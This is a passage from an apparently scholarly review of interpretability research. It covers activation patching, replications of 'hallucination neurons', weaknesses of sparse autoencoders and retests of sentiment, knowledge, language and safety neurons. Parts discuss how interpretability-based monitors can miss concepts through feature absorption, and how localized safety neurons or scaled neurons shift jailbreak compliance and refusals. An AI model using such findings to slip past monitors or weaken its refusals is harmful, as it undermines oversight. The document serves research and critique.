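Halving the activations was nearly harmless, and reversing their sign did far less damage than setting them to zero. These results make more sense if the model relies on the units having very large values, whatever their sign, than if the units mainly carry information about the text. If they mainly carried information, reversing the signal should usually do more harm than removing it. Sign might matter less because, for example, the model divides the residual stream by its size, and a large value and its negative affect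 that size equally. Replacing the activations with their averages would help test this explanation.

### Patching through a dormant pathway

Researchers sometimes change a direction across many neurons instead of individual neurons. In activation patching, they record the activations $h_A$ on one input and transfer part of them to a run on another input, whose activations are $h_B$. Along a direction $v$ of length 1, the patched activations are

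$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\, v$$

Even if the output changes to match input A, the model may not represent the relevant information along $v$. One example is a network with three neurons that has to output a number $x$, which is 1 for input A and 0 for input B.

- Neuron 1 has activation $x$, but nothing later in the network uses it.
- Neuron 2 is always 0, but the output would include twice its activation if it were ever active.
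- Neuron 3 has activation $x$, and the network adds it to the output. It does all the work.

Suppose we patch from A to B along the direction that combines neurons 1 and 2 equally, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The activations on B change from (0, 0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the output becomes 2 × 0.5 = 1, the same as for input A, even though neuron 3 is unchanged. The inputs differ in neuron 1, which has no influence on the output, and the patch uses this difference to activate neuron 2, which is normally inactive.

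Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found such a case in GPT-2 Small, on the same kind of sentence about Mary and John. They used an optimizer to find a direction in one MLP that seemed to carry the positions of the names, although earlier work had attributed a negligible role to this MLP. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP increased it by 8%.

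Wu and colleagues argued in a 2024 reply that such effects can still be meaningful. This is reasonable if the goal is to control the model, since the direction does change the output. It is a weaker defense if the goal is to find where the model normally keeps the information, because transferring the MLP's complete state leaves the dormant part unchanged. Still, a part having a larger effect than the whole doesn't prove an illusion, since the direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted as genuine after further tests also had a larger effect than patching everything at its site.

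The risk for single neurons depends on the type of intervention. Multiplying an activation of zero by three leaves it at zero, so the scaling used for H-neurons can't directly activate a silent neuron, but adding a fixed amount can. An optimizer that searches many directions for a large effect is especially likely to find dormant pathways, because it selects directions by the size of their effect, regardless of how they produce it.

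### Faults in measuring the outcome

A researcher can draw the wrong conclusion from a well-designed intervention by misreading what the model does afterwards. Hugo Nguyen's replication of the H-neuron study contains several examples. It is one person's work on one model, Gemma 3 4B, but Nguyen documented the mistakes along with the results.

The search found 38 neurons, which detected false trivia answers with 76.5% accuracy, close to the original 76.9%. *Week 2*, a progress log from March 2026, reports how scaling these neurons affected compliance on FaithEval, where a model complies by adopting false information from the prompt. Compliance was 64.2% with the neurons switched off and 70.5% with their activations tripled, a difference of 6.3 percentage points (95% interval 4.2 to 8.5). With eight random sets of 38 neurons, compliance stayed at about 66% throughout. Scaling just any 38 neurons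 therefore doesn't produce this effect, but scaling other equally active neurons might.

The average also doesn't show how few answers changed. Of 1,000 questions, the model always gave in on 600 and never gave in on 262, so the whole effect came from the other 138.

With a different prompt format, tripling the activations seemed to have the opposite effect, lowering measured compliance to 63.6%. The model had started answering with the text of an option, such as "Energy molecules", instead of its letter. The scoring program couldn't read 150 such answers and counted them as resistance. After Nguyen matched 140 of them to options by text, measured compliance rose to 72.1%.

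On a jailbreak benchmark, the problem was the limit on answer length. Nguyen first stopped each answer at 256 tokens, as Gao and colleagues had done, and harmful compliance was 6.2 percentage points higher with the neurons tripled than with them off. But with the neurons off, the model often began with a long disclaimer and reached the harmful part only after the cutoff. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, compliance was 30.4% with the neurons off and 33.4% with them tripled, a difference of 3.0 points (95% interval −1.2 to 7.2).

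The new interval includes both zero and 6.2, so *Week 2* goes too far in describing the original effect as falsified. The rerun also doesn't show how much truncation affected the original study, which used different prompts. In *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*, Nguyen suggests that the neurons make harmful answers worse rather than more frequent. On a graded scale, the share of highly actionable harmful answers rose from 3.8% to 14.0%. This explanation is plausible, but Nguyen adopted the graded scale after reading the answers, so the explanation needs to be tested on new prompts with random neurons as a control.

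The neuron with the largest weight, number 4288 in layer 20, was also unremarkable. Its own AUROC was 0.590, compared with 0.703 for the best single neuron. In the log, it was missing from the classifier under a tighter penalty, where accuracy was still 69.5%, and it only fell in rank under looser ones. Nguyen's essay reports the reverse, that the neuron vanishes when the penalty loosens.

### Which intervention supports which claim

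| Intervention | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the chosen neurons with typical values | Necessity, if the behavior disappears | Whether backups hide their role, if nothing changes |
| Replace all other neurons in a stated part of the network | Sufficiency within that part | What attention and the other layers contribute |
| Amplify the chosen neurons or patch in other activations | That they can change the behavior | Whether they normally produce it |
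| Repeat the same intervention on other tasks | Specificity, if only the target changes | Effects on tasks that nobody tested |

The best evidence for the H-neurons is in the third row. Nguyen's controls support Gao and colleagues' finding that amplifying these neurons makes the model give in more often. Switching them off lowered compliance on FaithEval by only about two points, from roughly 66% to 64.2%, so the model can adopt false information without them. In the March log, Nguyen acknowledges not yet having checked whether tripling the activations damages reasoning, fluency or factual accuracy, so specificity remains untested in the replication.

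## Do learned features avoid these problems?

Some researchers turned from neurons to sparse autoencoder features, hoping that each feature would represent a single concept. If each one did, a "hallucination feature" would be a better find than a handful of H-neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let $h$ be a model's activations at one token, such as the 2,304 numbers in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. The encoder turns $h$ into a much longer list $z$, with one number for each feature, and the decoder tries to rebuild $h$ from that list:

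$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the $z_j$ to zero. The original version, ReLU, zeroes the negative values, while TopK keeps only the $k$ largest. With ReLU, training minimizes

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

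The first term penalizes reconstruction error and the second penalizes activity, so that only a few features are active at once. TopK doesn't need the second term because it fixes the number of active features.

Under the superposition hypothesis, $h$ is a sum of a few concept directions drawn from a very large set. A dictionary with one direction per concept could reconstruct $h$ accurately with few active features, so training should favor it. But the loss doesn't measure whether features match concepts, and other dictionaries may also achieve a low loss.

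In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether autoencoders recover the true features of artificial activations, for which those features were known. The true features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time and some active far more often than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three each recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. An autoencoder that reconstructs activations well could therefore easily lack a feature for a rare concept.

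### A longer list to search

Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B with 73,728 features for a single layer, and some other dictionaries have a million. For labels on 300 examples, the formula used earlier for noise neurons gives a typical best correlation of 0.21 among 2,304 noise units, 0.26 among 73,728 and 0.29 among a million. The larger search therefore makes chance findings only somewhat stronger.

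Sparse features can also look predictive by chance. Suppose half of all answers are false, and 10,000 features unrelated to falsehood are each active on ten of the answers in a sample. About ten of these features will be active only on false answers. Each would look like a perfectly precise hallucination detector, and their top examples might have a topic in common. Testing them on new answers would show that they don't detect falsehood, but that takes a lot of data if the features are rarely active.

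### Readable features in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of these models with random weights. Some random versions kept the trained word embeddings. The others were entirely random and included the original models as they were before training.

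For each dictionary, a language model wrote explanations of 100 features. It then read passages with some tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature. In Pythia-6.9B, the AUROC curves for the trained and random versions overlapped. AUROC stayed near 0.5 in a control that replaced every token's embedding with random noise. In the smallest models, the random versions did worse than the trained ones.

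The features in random networks were readable because they were simple. In the untrained Pythia-6.9B, for example, one feature in layer 12 responded to the word "trainers" and one in layer 4 to "papers". Like the random BERT, these networks still pass along which words they received, and an autoencoder can recover this. Features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens in the trained models but not in the random ones. Some features of the trained model responded to many different tokens and still fit their explanations.

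A high score means the explanation fits the feature, which can be true even if the network never learned the concept. Someone who finds a readable feature, such as one for obscure names, should check whether a copy of the model with random weights has one too. Heap and colleagues don't conclude that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

### How good is a random dictionary?

Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the autoencoder rather than the language model. One version had fixed random directions $d_j$ and a trained encoder. Another had a fixed random encoder, so training could adjust only the directions and each feature's activation threshold. In a third, the directions could change during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

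The table shows the results for a variant of TopK in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The accuracies are for probes that use the best one or five features to detect concepts such as a text's language or topic. Guessing gives 50%. The editing score measures whether swapping feature values can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its output that Parisians speak French. It averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others.

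| Dictionary | Variance explained | One feature | Five features | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 72.1% | 84.9% | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 79% | 65.9% | 72.3% | 0.728 |
| Random directions | 57% | 69.2% | 79.7% | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 48% | 63.8% | 73.1% | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that random baselines match fully trained autoencoders. Their main comparison takes the probing result from one baseline and the editing result from another. The baseline that matched the trained autoencoder at editing was also far from random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to a concept it has learned, compared with typically about 0.02 for a random direction in this space.

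The probes read the encoder's output, so the random encoder is the strictest baseline for detection. Its best single feature beat guessing by 14 points, compared with 22 for the trained encoder's best feature. For editing, a method that changed nothing would score 0.5, so fixed random directions achieved little. Training clearly helps, but the random encoder achieved well over half of a single feature's apparent success at detection. A paper that reported only the 72.1% would mislead readers.

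### Two runs, two dictionaries

Repeated training runs produce different features, much as repeated searches often return different neurons. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder weights. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

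Only 30% of features were shared between dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% between dictionaries of about 33,000 for Pythia-160M. Even across nine Pythia-160M dictionaries, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. The most similar feature in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10, so a researcher who had trained only that dictionary would not have found it. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up the activations, rather than as a list of the features the model uses.

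In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 to see which features reappear across runs. About 52% of features were stable, meaning that a similar direction appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, appearing in at most 5%. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of runs, much higher than the shares above, partly because the dictionaries were smaller and the matching rule used only the decoder.

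The unstable features mattered less than the stable ones. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions only slightly, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them to make up for their lower activity. Explanations of unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features.

Unstable features also tended to occupy the same region of the activation space in every run, although their individual directions changed. For instance, if several concepts lie in one plane, different runs may learn different sets of directions within it. In an artificial dataset built this way, autoencoders found the plane but not the original directions. An unstable feature that is claimed to represent a concept may therefore be an arbitrary direction, even if the region it lies in reflects a real group of concepts.

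Stability also distinguished a trained GPT-2 from a random one, whose dictionaries had few stable features. Explanation scores could be high for both.

### Do features beat simple probes?

If features match a model's concepts, they should make good detectors, especially when data is scarce or messy. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification datasets, mainly using Gemma 2 9B. They chose the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on them. They compared it with five ordinary methods, such as logistic regression, that used the model's activations directly.

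For each dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to choose a method, once with feature probes among the candidates and once without, and compared the test results. With plenty of balanced data, they chose a feature probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including feature probes slightly lowered average performance. Feature probes gave no meaningful average improvement with scarce or unbalanced data either, and they did worse than logistic regression when some training labels were wrong.

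Earlier work had found a small advantage for features. Kantamneni and colleagues produced a similar advantage by letting the feature probe use the whole prompt while the other probe used only the last token. On 60 of the datasets, this raised the share of wins for feature probes from about 2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when the other probe could also learn which tokens to use. They also object to this mismatch in a 2025 study by Gallifant and colleagues, in which feature probes won on safety-related datasets. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns against attributing the whole disagreement to the mismatch, since the studies also used different features and classifiers.

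Later results mostly favor simple probes. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations with known features. Linear probes for the 4,096 most common features reached an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best autoencoder. Label errors can't explain this gap, but the probes had the advantage of labels for every feature, while the autoencoder learned its dictionary without any.

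For hallucination, the results are closer to a tie. In the study where removing 200 features made Qwen3.6-27B give more wrong answers, Vicentino also measured how well the best single feature distinguished familiar from unfamiliar entities. Its AUROC was 0.814, against 0.887 for logistic regression and 0.859 for a probe based on the difference between class averages. The differences were not statistically significant. A single feature this close might be useful if people can interpret it, but it offers no gain in accuracy.

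### A silent feature doesn't mean an absent concept

A larger dictionary may divide one concept among several features, which is called feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives an example from Gemma 2 2B, in which one feature is for tokens that begin with a lowercase L and another is for tokens that begin with an uppercase L. Splitting is fairly harmless if the researcher notices it, because the two features together still cover the concept.

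Feature absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to detect tokens starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It did not activate on "short", although the model could identify the word's first letter. A feature for "short" activated instead, and its direction included some of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's score for the correct letter relative to other letters. Ablating it had little effect when they first removed the "starts with S" part from its direction.

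The sparsity penalty encourages this. Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $c$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular. Whenever the model represents "short", the autoencoder has to rebuild $p + c$. Two features with directions $p$ and $c$ can do this exactly, each with an activation of 1, for a total penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature with direction $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ can also do it exactly, with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$ and a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. The autoencoder therefore has a lower loss if the "starts with S" feature does not activate on this word.

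Chanin and colleagues observed the same thing in a simulation with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, the more general feature stopped responding when both were present. They also found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The language-model tests covered only first letters, so the rate for concepts such as falsehood is unknown.

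Absorption is a serious problem for monitoring. A feature for false statements might respond to false claims about history and geography but not medicine, because a separate feature for false medical claims has absorbed the concept. When the general feature is inactive, the model may still represent the statement as false. The general feature's top examples wouldn't reveal this gap, since they show only cases where the feature is active.

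A feature can also be narrower than its label. Kantamneni and colleagues found one that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after they translated the prompts into French. It didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

### What better training can fix, and what features are good for

Some of these failures depend on how researchers train the autoencoder. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several methods on the same layer of GPT-2, with about 60 features active per token. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several numbers of active features.

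| Method | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 88% | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

Switching from TopK to JumpReLU removes about two thirds of the unstable features and barely worsens reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several runs, dropped near-duplicates, and started a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary was more stable than an ordinary one and reconstructed activations almost as well. Longer training alone was not enough, since about 8% of TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Stability also doesn't rule out absorption, which could happen in the same way in every run.

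Choosing features more carefully can also help. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model read the descriptions of the top eight features for a task and discard those that looked irrelevant. On two tasks, this raised the AUROC on altered prompts by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were small compared with the drop from altering the prompts.

The best argument for features is that they can suggest what to look for when nobody has labeled the concept yet. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that ranks 6,144 features by how a classifier behaves on the texts that activate them. A user might come to suspect that the classifier often fails on one kind of text, then test this directly.

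Kantamneni and colleagues found two such leads themselves. One feature distinguished human from AI-written text with an AUROC of 0.82 but responded mainly to punctuation. In the dataset, AI texts more often ended with a period and human texts with a space. Another feature responded to ungrammatical sentences but did not match many of the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. When three language models judged 1,000 sentences from that dataset, their majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. On the sentences with disputed labels, the feature matched the vote more often than logistic regression did, perhaps because a single feature has little capacity to fit wrong labels.

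Logistic regression could have revealed both problems, but it gives only one direction for the whole task. A dictionary of learned features gives many separate candidates, often with descriptions already written. Ordinary neurons may serve the same purpose, since Arora and colleagues found that they describe a model's computations about as sparsely as features do.

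## Which earlier neuron claims held up when retested?

Researchers were naming neurons after behaviors long before the H-neurons, and others have since retested several of the best-known claims. A claim can fail a retest in three ways: the result may not reproduce, the numbers may reproduce but not support the original interpretation, or the result may hold only for the original model or data.

### The sentiment neuron (2017)

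Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network to predict the next byte of more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. A recurrent network is an older kind of language model that reads text one step at a time and carries a running memory. When they trained a classifier on the 4,096 units of that memory to tell positive reviews from negative ones, one unit stood out. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB movie reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units. With the unit fixed at 1 or −1, the network wrote positive or negative reviews respectively, though the negative ones sometimes included a cheerful sentence. They suggested that this unit held almost everything the network retained about sentiment.

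Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, retested the sentiment neuron with the original weights and with a network they trained themselves. Both networks had one, although it had the opposite sign in the new network, so it was not an accident of one training run. Researchers call neurons that recur across separately trained networks universal. Such neurons may be a minority, since the 2026 comparison of Pythia-160M with GPT-2 matched only about 7% of Pythia's MLP neurons.

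Donnelly and Roegiest then trained classifiers with and without the neuron. These are the accuracies on four sets of reviews:

| Units given to the classifier | Movie sentences (SST) | Short movie reviews (MR) | Product reviews (CR) | Full movie reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.8% | 87.5% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.9% | 87.0% | 90.7% | 91.8% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.5% | 84.5% | 88.3% | 91.5% |

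Removing the neuron had little effect, so the other units contain much the same information. On the movie sentences, most of 1,000 random sets of 100 units outperformed the neuron.

Donnelly and Roegiest conclude that the neuron doesn't contain all or most of the knowledge needed to detect sentiment. They are right that it doesn't contain all of it, but it seems to contain most. On the movie sentences, where guessing is about 50% accurate, the neuron alone achieves 92% of the full classifier's improvement over guessing. It is also a weak criticism of one unit that a hundred others can beat it. The retest does refute the idea that only this neuron carries the information.

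Donnelly and Roegiest's experiment also did not test whether the network uses the neuron. They removed the neuron from the classifier's input but left it in place while the network processed the text, so other units may have received some of their information from it. The original experiment with generated reviews remains decent evidence that the neuron can affect the text the network generates.

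The detector also had a weakness. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every movie sentence cut the accuracy of the full classifier from 91.8% to 52.2%, because the final memory state depends heavily on the last few words. A classifier that used each unit's average over the whole text stayed at about 89%.

Like the older recurrent network, a range of newer language models represent sentiment compactly, but not in one neuron. According to *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, a single direction across many neurons captures most of the sentiment information in these models, and interventions show that it affects their output. Another version of the same work, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), describes neurons in GPT-2 Small that seem to adjust this direction. For example, one responds to words like "however" after something negative.

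### Class-selective units in image networks (2018–2020)

Many units in image classifiers respond mainly to one class of image, and it is natural to assume that these are the important ones. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this assumption. They scored each unit by comparing its average activation on its favorite class, $\mu_{\max}$, with its average on all the other classes, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$:

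$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

A selectivity score of 0 means the unit responds equally to every class, and 1 means it responds to only one. The researchers then silenced units one at a time and measured the damage to the network's predictions. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network for the ten-class image set CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, although nearly all of this effect came from the early layers. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, there was no sign that selective units mattered more.

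Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that average accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. They silenced a unit that responds to beds in a network that recognizes 365 kinds of places. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Silencing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. A 50-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.14 points, so it is easy to miss.

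When a search covers many neurons, the largest of 365 drops can look impressive by chance. If silencing a unit randomly changed whether the network was right on 10% of the 200 test images in each class, the largest drop would typically be about 6.5 points. Drops of 23 and 50 points are far larger than that, and they occurred in classes that fit the units. Zhou and colleagues also confirmed the original result that selectivity predicted the overall damage poorly, although it did predict the largest drop in any one class.

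Both experiments silenced units in finished networks, which had learned to rely on whatever units they had. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, instead asked whether networks need to learn selective units in the first place. They added a term to the training objective:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha \times \text{mean selectivity}$$

A negative $\alpha$ penalizes selectivity and a positive one rewards it. With a moderate penalty, mean selectivity in a network trained on Tiny ImageNet fell from 0.35 to 0.22, and accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. With a stronger penalty, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as in an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2%. Even a small reward for selectivity lowered accuracy, and a strong one brought accuracy on Tiny ImageNet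 down to about 25%.

A network's selectivity could shift from single units to combinations of units rather than decrease overall. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the most selective combination in each layer. These combinations generally became less selective too, except in the last two layers examined.

Training with the penalty is a better way than ablation to show that selective units are dispensable, but it doesn't test whether an ordinary network relies on the ones it has. Although a network trained with the penalty can do without a waterfall unit, silencing one in an ordinary network still lowers its accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

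The evidence comes from image classifiers and may not carry over to language models, and later work has complicated it. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) mentions a study that silenced several units together and found selectivity mildly beneficial, perhaps because several units do the same job. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity is important during the first passes through the training data. A selective unit can matter for its own class, or for a while during training, but we can't infer from its selectivity how much the whole network depends on it.

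### Knowledge neurons (2021)

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, claimed to have found the neurons that express individual facts in BERT. They gave the model several prompts for each fact, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and scored every MLP neuron by integrated gradients. If $P(v)$ is the probability of the right answer when neuron $j$ has activation $v$, and $\bar a_j$ is its normal activation, the score is

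$$\mathrm{Attr}_j = \bar a_j \int_0^1 P'(\gamma \bar a_j)\, d\gamma = P(\bar a_j) - P(0)$$

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" kept neurons that scored at least 20% of the maximum on most of the prompts for a fact. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, but that average is weak evidence of how BERT stores facts, because the paper adjusted the required share of prompts until the average was between two and five.

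Silencing the neurons that Dai and colleagues selected lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Neurons chosen for their high activation had almost no effect. But a neuron's score equals the probability lost when that neuron goes to zero, although the paper doesn't write out this half of the equation. The test was therefore circular unless it used different prompts from those used to score the neurons.

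Their editing experiment is more informative. To change a fact, they altered the output vectors of about four neurons, subtracting the word embedding of the old answer and adding eight times that of the new answer. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. But random neurons are a weak baseline here too, because many are inactive on a given prompt.

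Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. The search found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". It found the plural neuron for every noun they paired with "these" or "those". Silencing that neuron made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely, even though the search had not used them. It also reduced the likelihood of "scattered", which is not a plural word but often comes before plural nouns.

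The method works on grammar about as well as on facts, but silencing the neurons changed the model's choice between the right and wrong form in at most 5.2% of cases. In an earlier evaluation that Niu and colleagues cite, the original editing method also did poorly on facts in other models, succeeding between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

"What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?" argues that MLP neurons store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. Part of its evidence comes from ROME, a stronger method that edits an MLP's weight matrix. After an edit to GPT-2 XL, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. If the edit had changed what the model knew about toothaches, both answers should have changed.

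Finding grammar neurons with the same method doesn't by itself show that the fact neurons are not about facts, since a good method might find both. ROME's failures also don't directly concern the neurons that Dai and colleagues selected. The stronger objection is that intervening on these neurons shifts the model's probabilities but usually doesn't change its answer, which the rest of the model still determines.

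There is a further problem with using edits as evidence of where a fact is stored. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, knew. They located each fact by causal tracing:

1. Add noise to the subject of the prompt, so that the model no longer gives the right answer.
2. Restore the normal MLP activations in a few neighboring layers.
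3. Measure how much of the right answer's probability comes back.

They then used ROME to change each fact at various layers. The correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual choice, and close to zero at most other layers. It should have been positive if facts are easiest to change where they are stored. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

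These figures need some care. Edits reached an average score of at least 96% at every layer they tried except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But that is also what makes the result damaging for claims based on editing. If an edit works almost anywhere, its success at one place is no evidence that the fact was stored there. (The experiment compared layers, so it can't tell us how single neurons would do.)

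More recent work looks for neurons that handle a type of fact rather than a single fact. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) examined relations such as the one between a company and the person who runs it. Silencing more of a relation's neurons damaged more facts, some neurons served several relations, and the important neurons varied from fact to fact, so four neurons per fact was probably never a good description.

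### Language neurons (2024–2025)

In 2024, Tang and colleagues proposed a way to find neurons specific to one language. Let $p_l$ be how often a neuron is active on text in language $l$, divided by the sum of this over all languages. The neuron's score is the entropy

$$\mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_l p_l \log p_l$$

A neuron active in only one language scores 0, while one equally active in 16 languages scores 2.77. Silencing low-scoring neurons made a model worse at writing in the corresponding language.

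Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tried to use language-specific neurons to improve Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B. They trained each model on a task in English and tested it in other languages, such as Hindi and Vietnamese. During the test, they set the target language's neurons to various typical values, hoping to improve how the model handled that language. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, the largest gain was 0.6 points, and many settings lowered the score. Fine-tuning the language neurons helped no more than fine-tuning random ones, although both versions also trained the attention layers, which may have been enough for the task.

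The original effect reproduced. Setting the neurons to zero made the models clearly worse at predicting text. In Mondal and colleagues' question-answering results, zeroing the neurons chosen by LAPE also degraded performance, which contradicts their statement that zeroing did not significantly degrade performance on tasks. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers before and after zeroing. The other selection method chose neurons by how often their activation exceeds a high percentile.

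| Model and selection method | Vietnamese | Hindi | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, LAPE | 41 → 32 | 38 → 23 | 56 → 33 |
| Llama 3.1, percentile | 41 → 42 | 38 → 38 | 56 → 55 |
| Mistral Nemo, LAPE | 39 → 13 | 38 → 22 | 47 → 14 |
| Mistral Nemo, percentile | 39 → 39 | 38 → 33 | 47 → 48 |

The LAPE neurons look fairly important in this retest, so it supports the original claim better than its title suggests. The two methods selected largely different neurons and only one set was needed, so the label "language neuron" depends heavily on the method.

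The hope that these neurons control a model's competence in a language went beyond what the ablations had shown, and it did not hold up, though the question is still open. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) explores whether neurons shared between languages can help instead. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) describes neurons that move a model's internal state between a shared space of meanings and spaces for particular languages. Only some of these neurons are specific to one language.

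### Safety neurons (2024–2026)

Claims about safety neurons are newer, and retests have given conflicting results. According to Cavus and colleagues, an early paper by Chen and others reported that intervening on about 5% of neurons restored 90% of a model's safety behavior, and that repeated runs found mostly the same neurons.

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, compared four methods for locating safety in a model's parameters, at scales from single weights to whole layers. They used ten datasets and four model families. The regions the methods found overlapped only slightly to moderately. Excluding parameters that also mattered for harmless requests should have isolated safety more cleanly, but it significantly reduced the overlap.

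*NeST* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. Its safety neurons had an average Jaccard similarity of 90.2% across different sets of harmful prompts, and the similarity was about as high in Llama models when only the probe's random seed changed. The two results are compatible. The *NeST* comparison kept the harmless prompts and the search method fixed, and a probe that is always given the same harmless prompts is likely to choose the same neurons. The result shows that one procedure can be stable, but not that another procedure would find the same neurons. Eswar and colleagues used two attribution methods to change refusals, and the neurons the methods selected overlapped very little.

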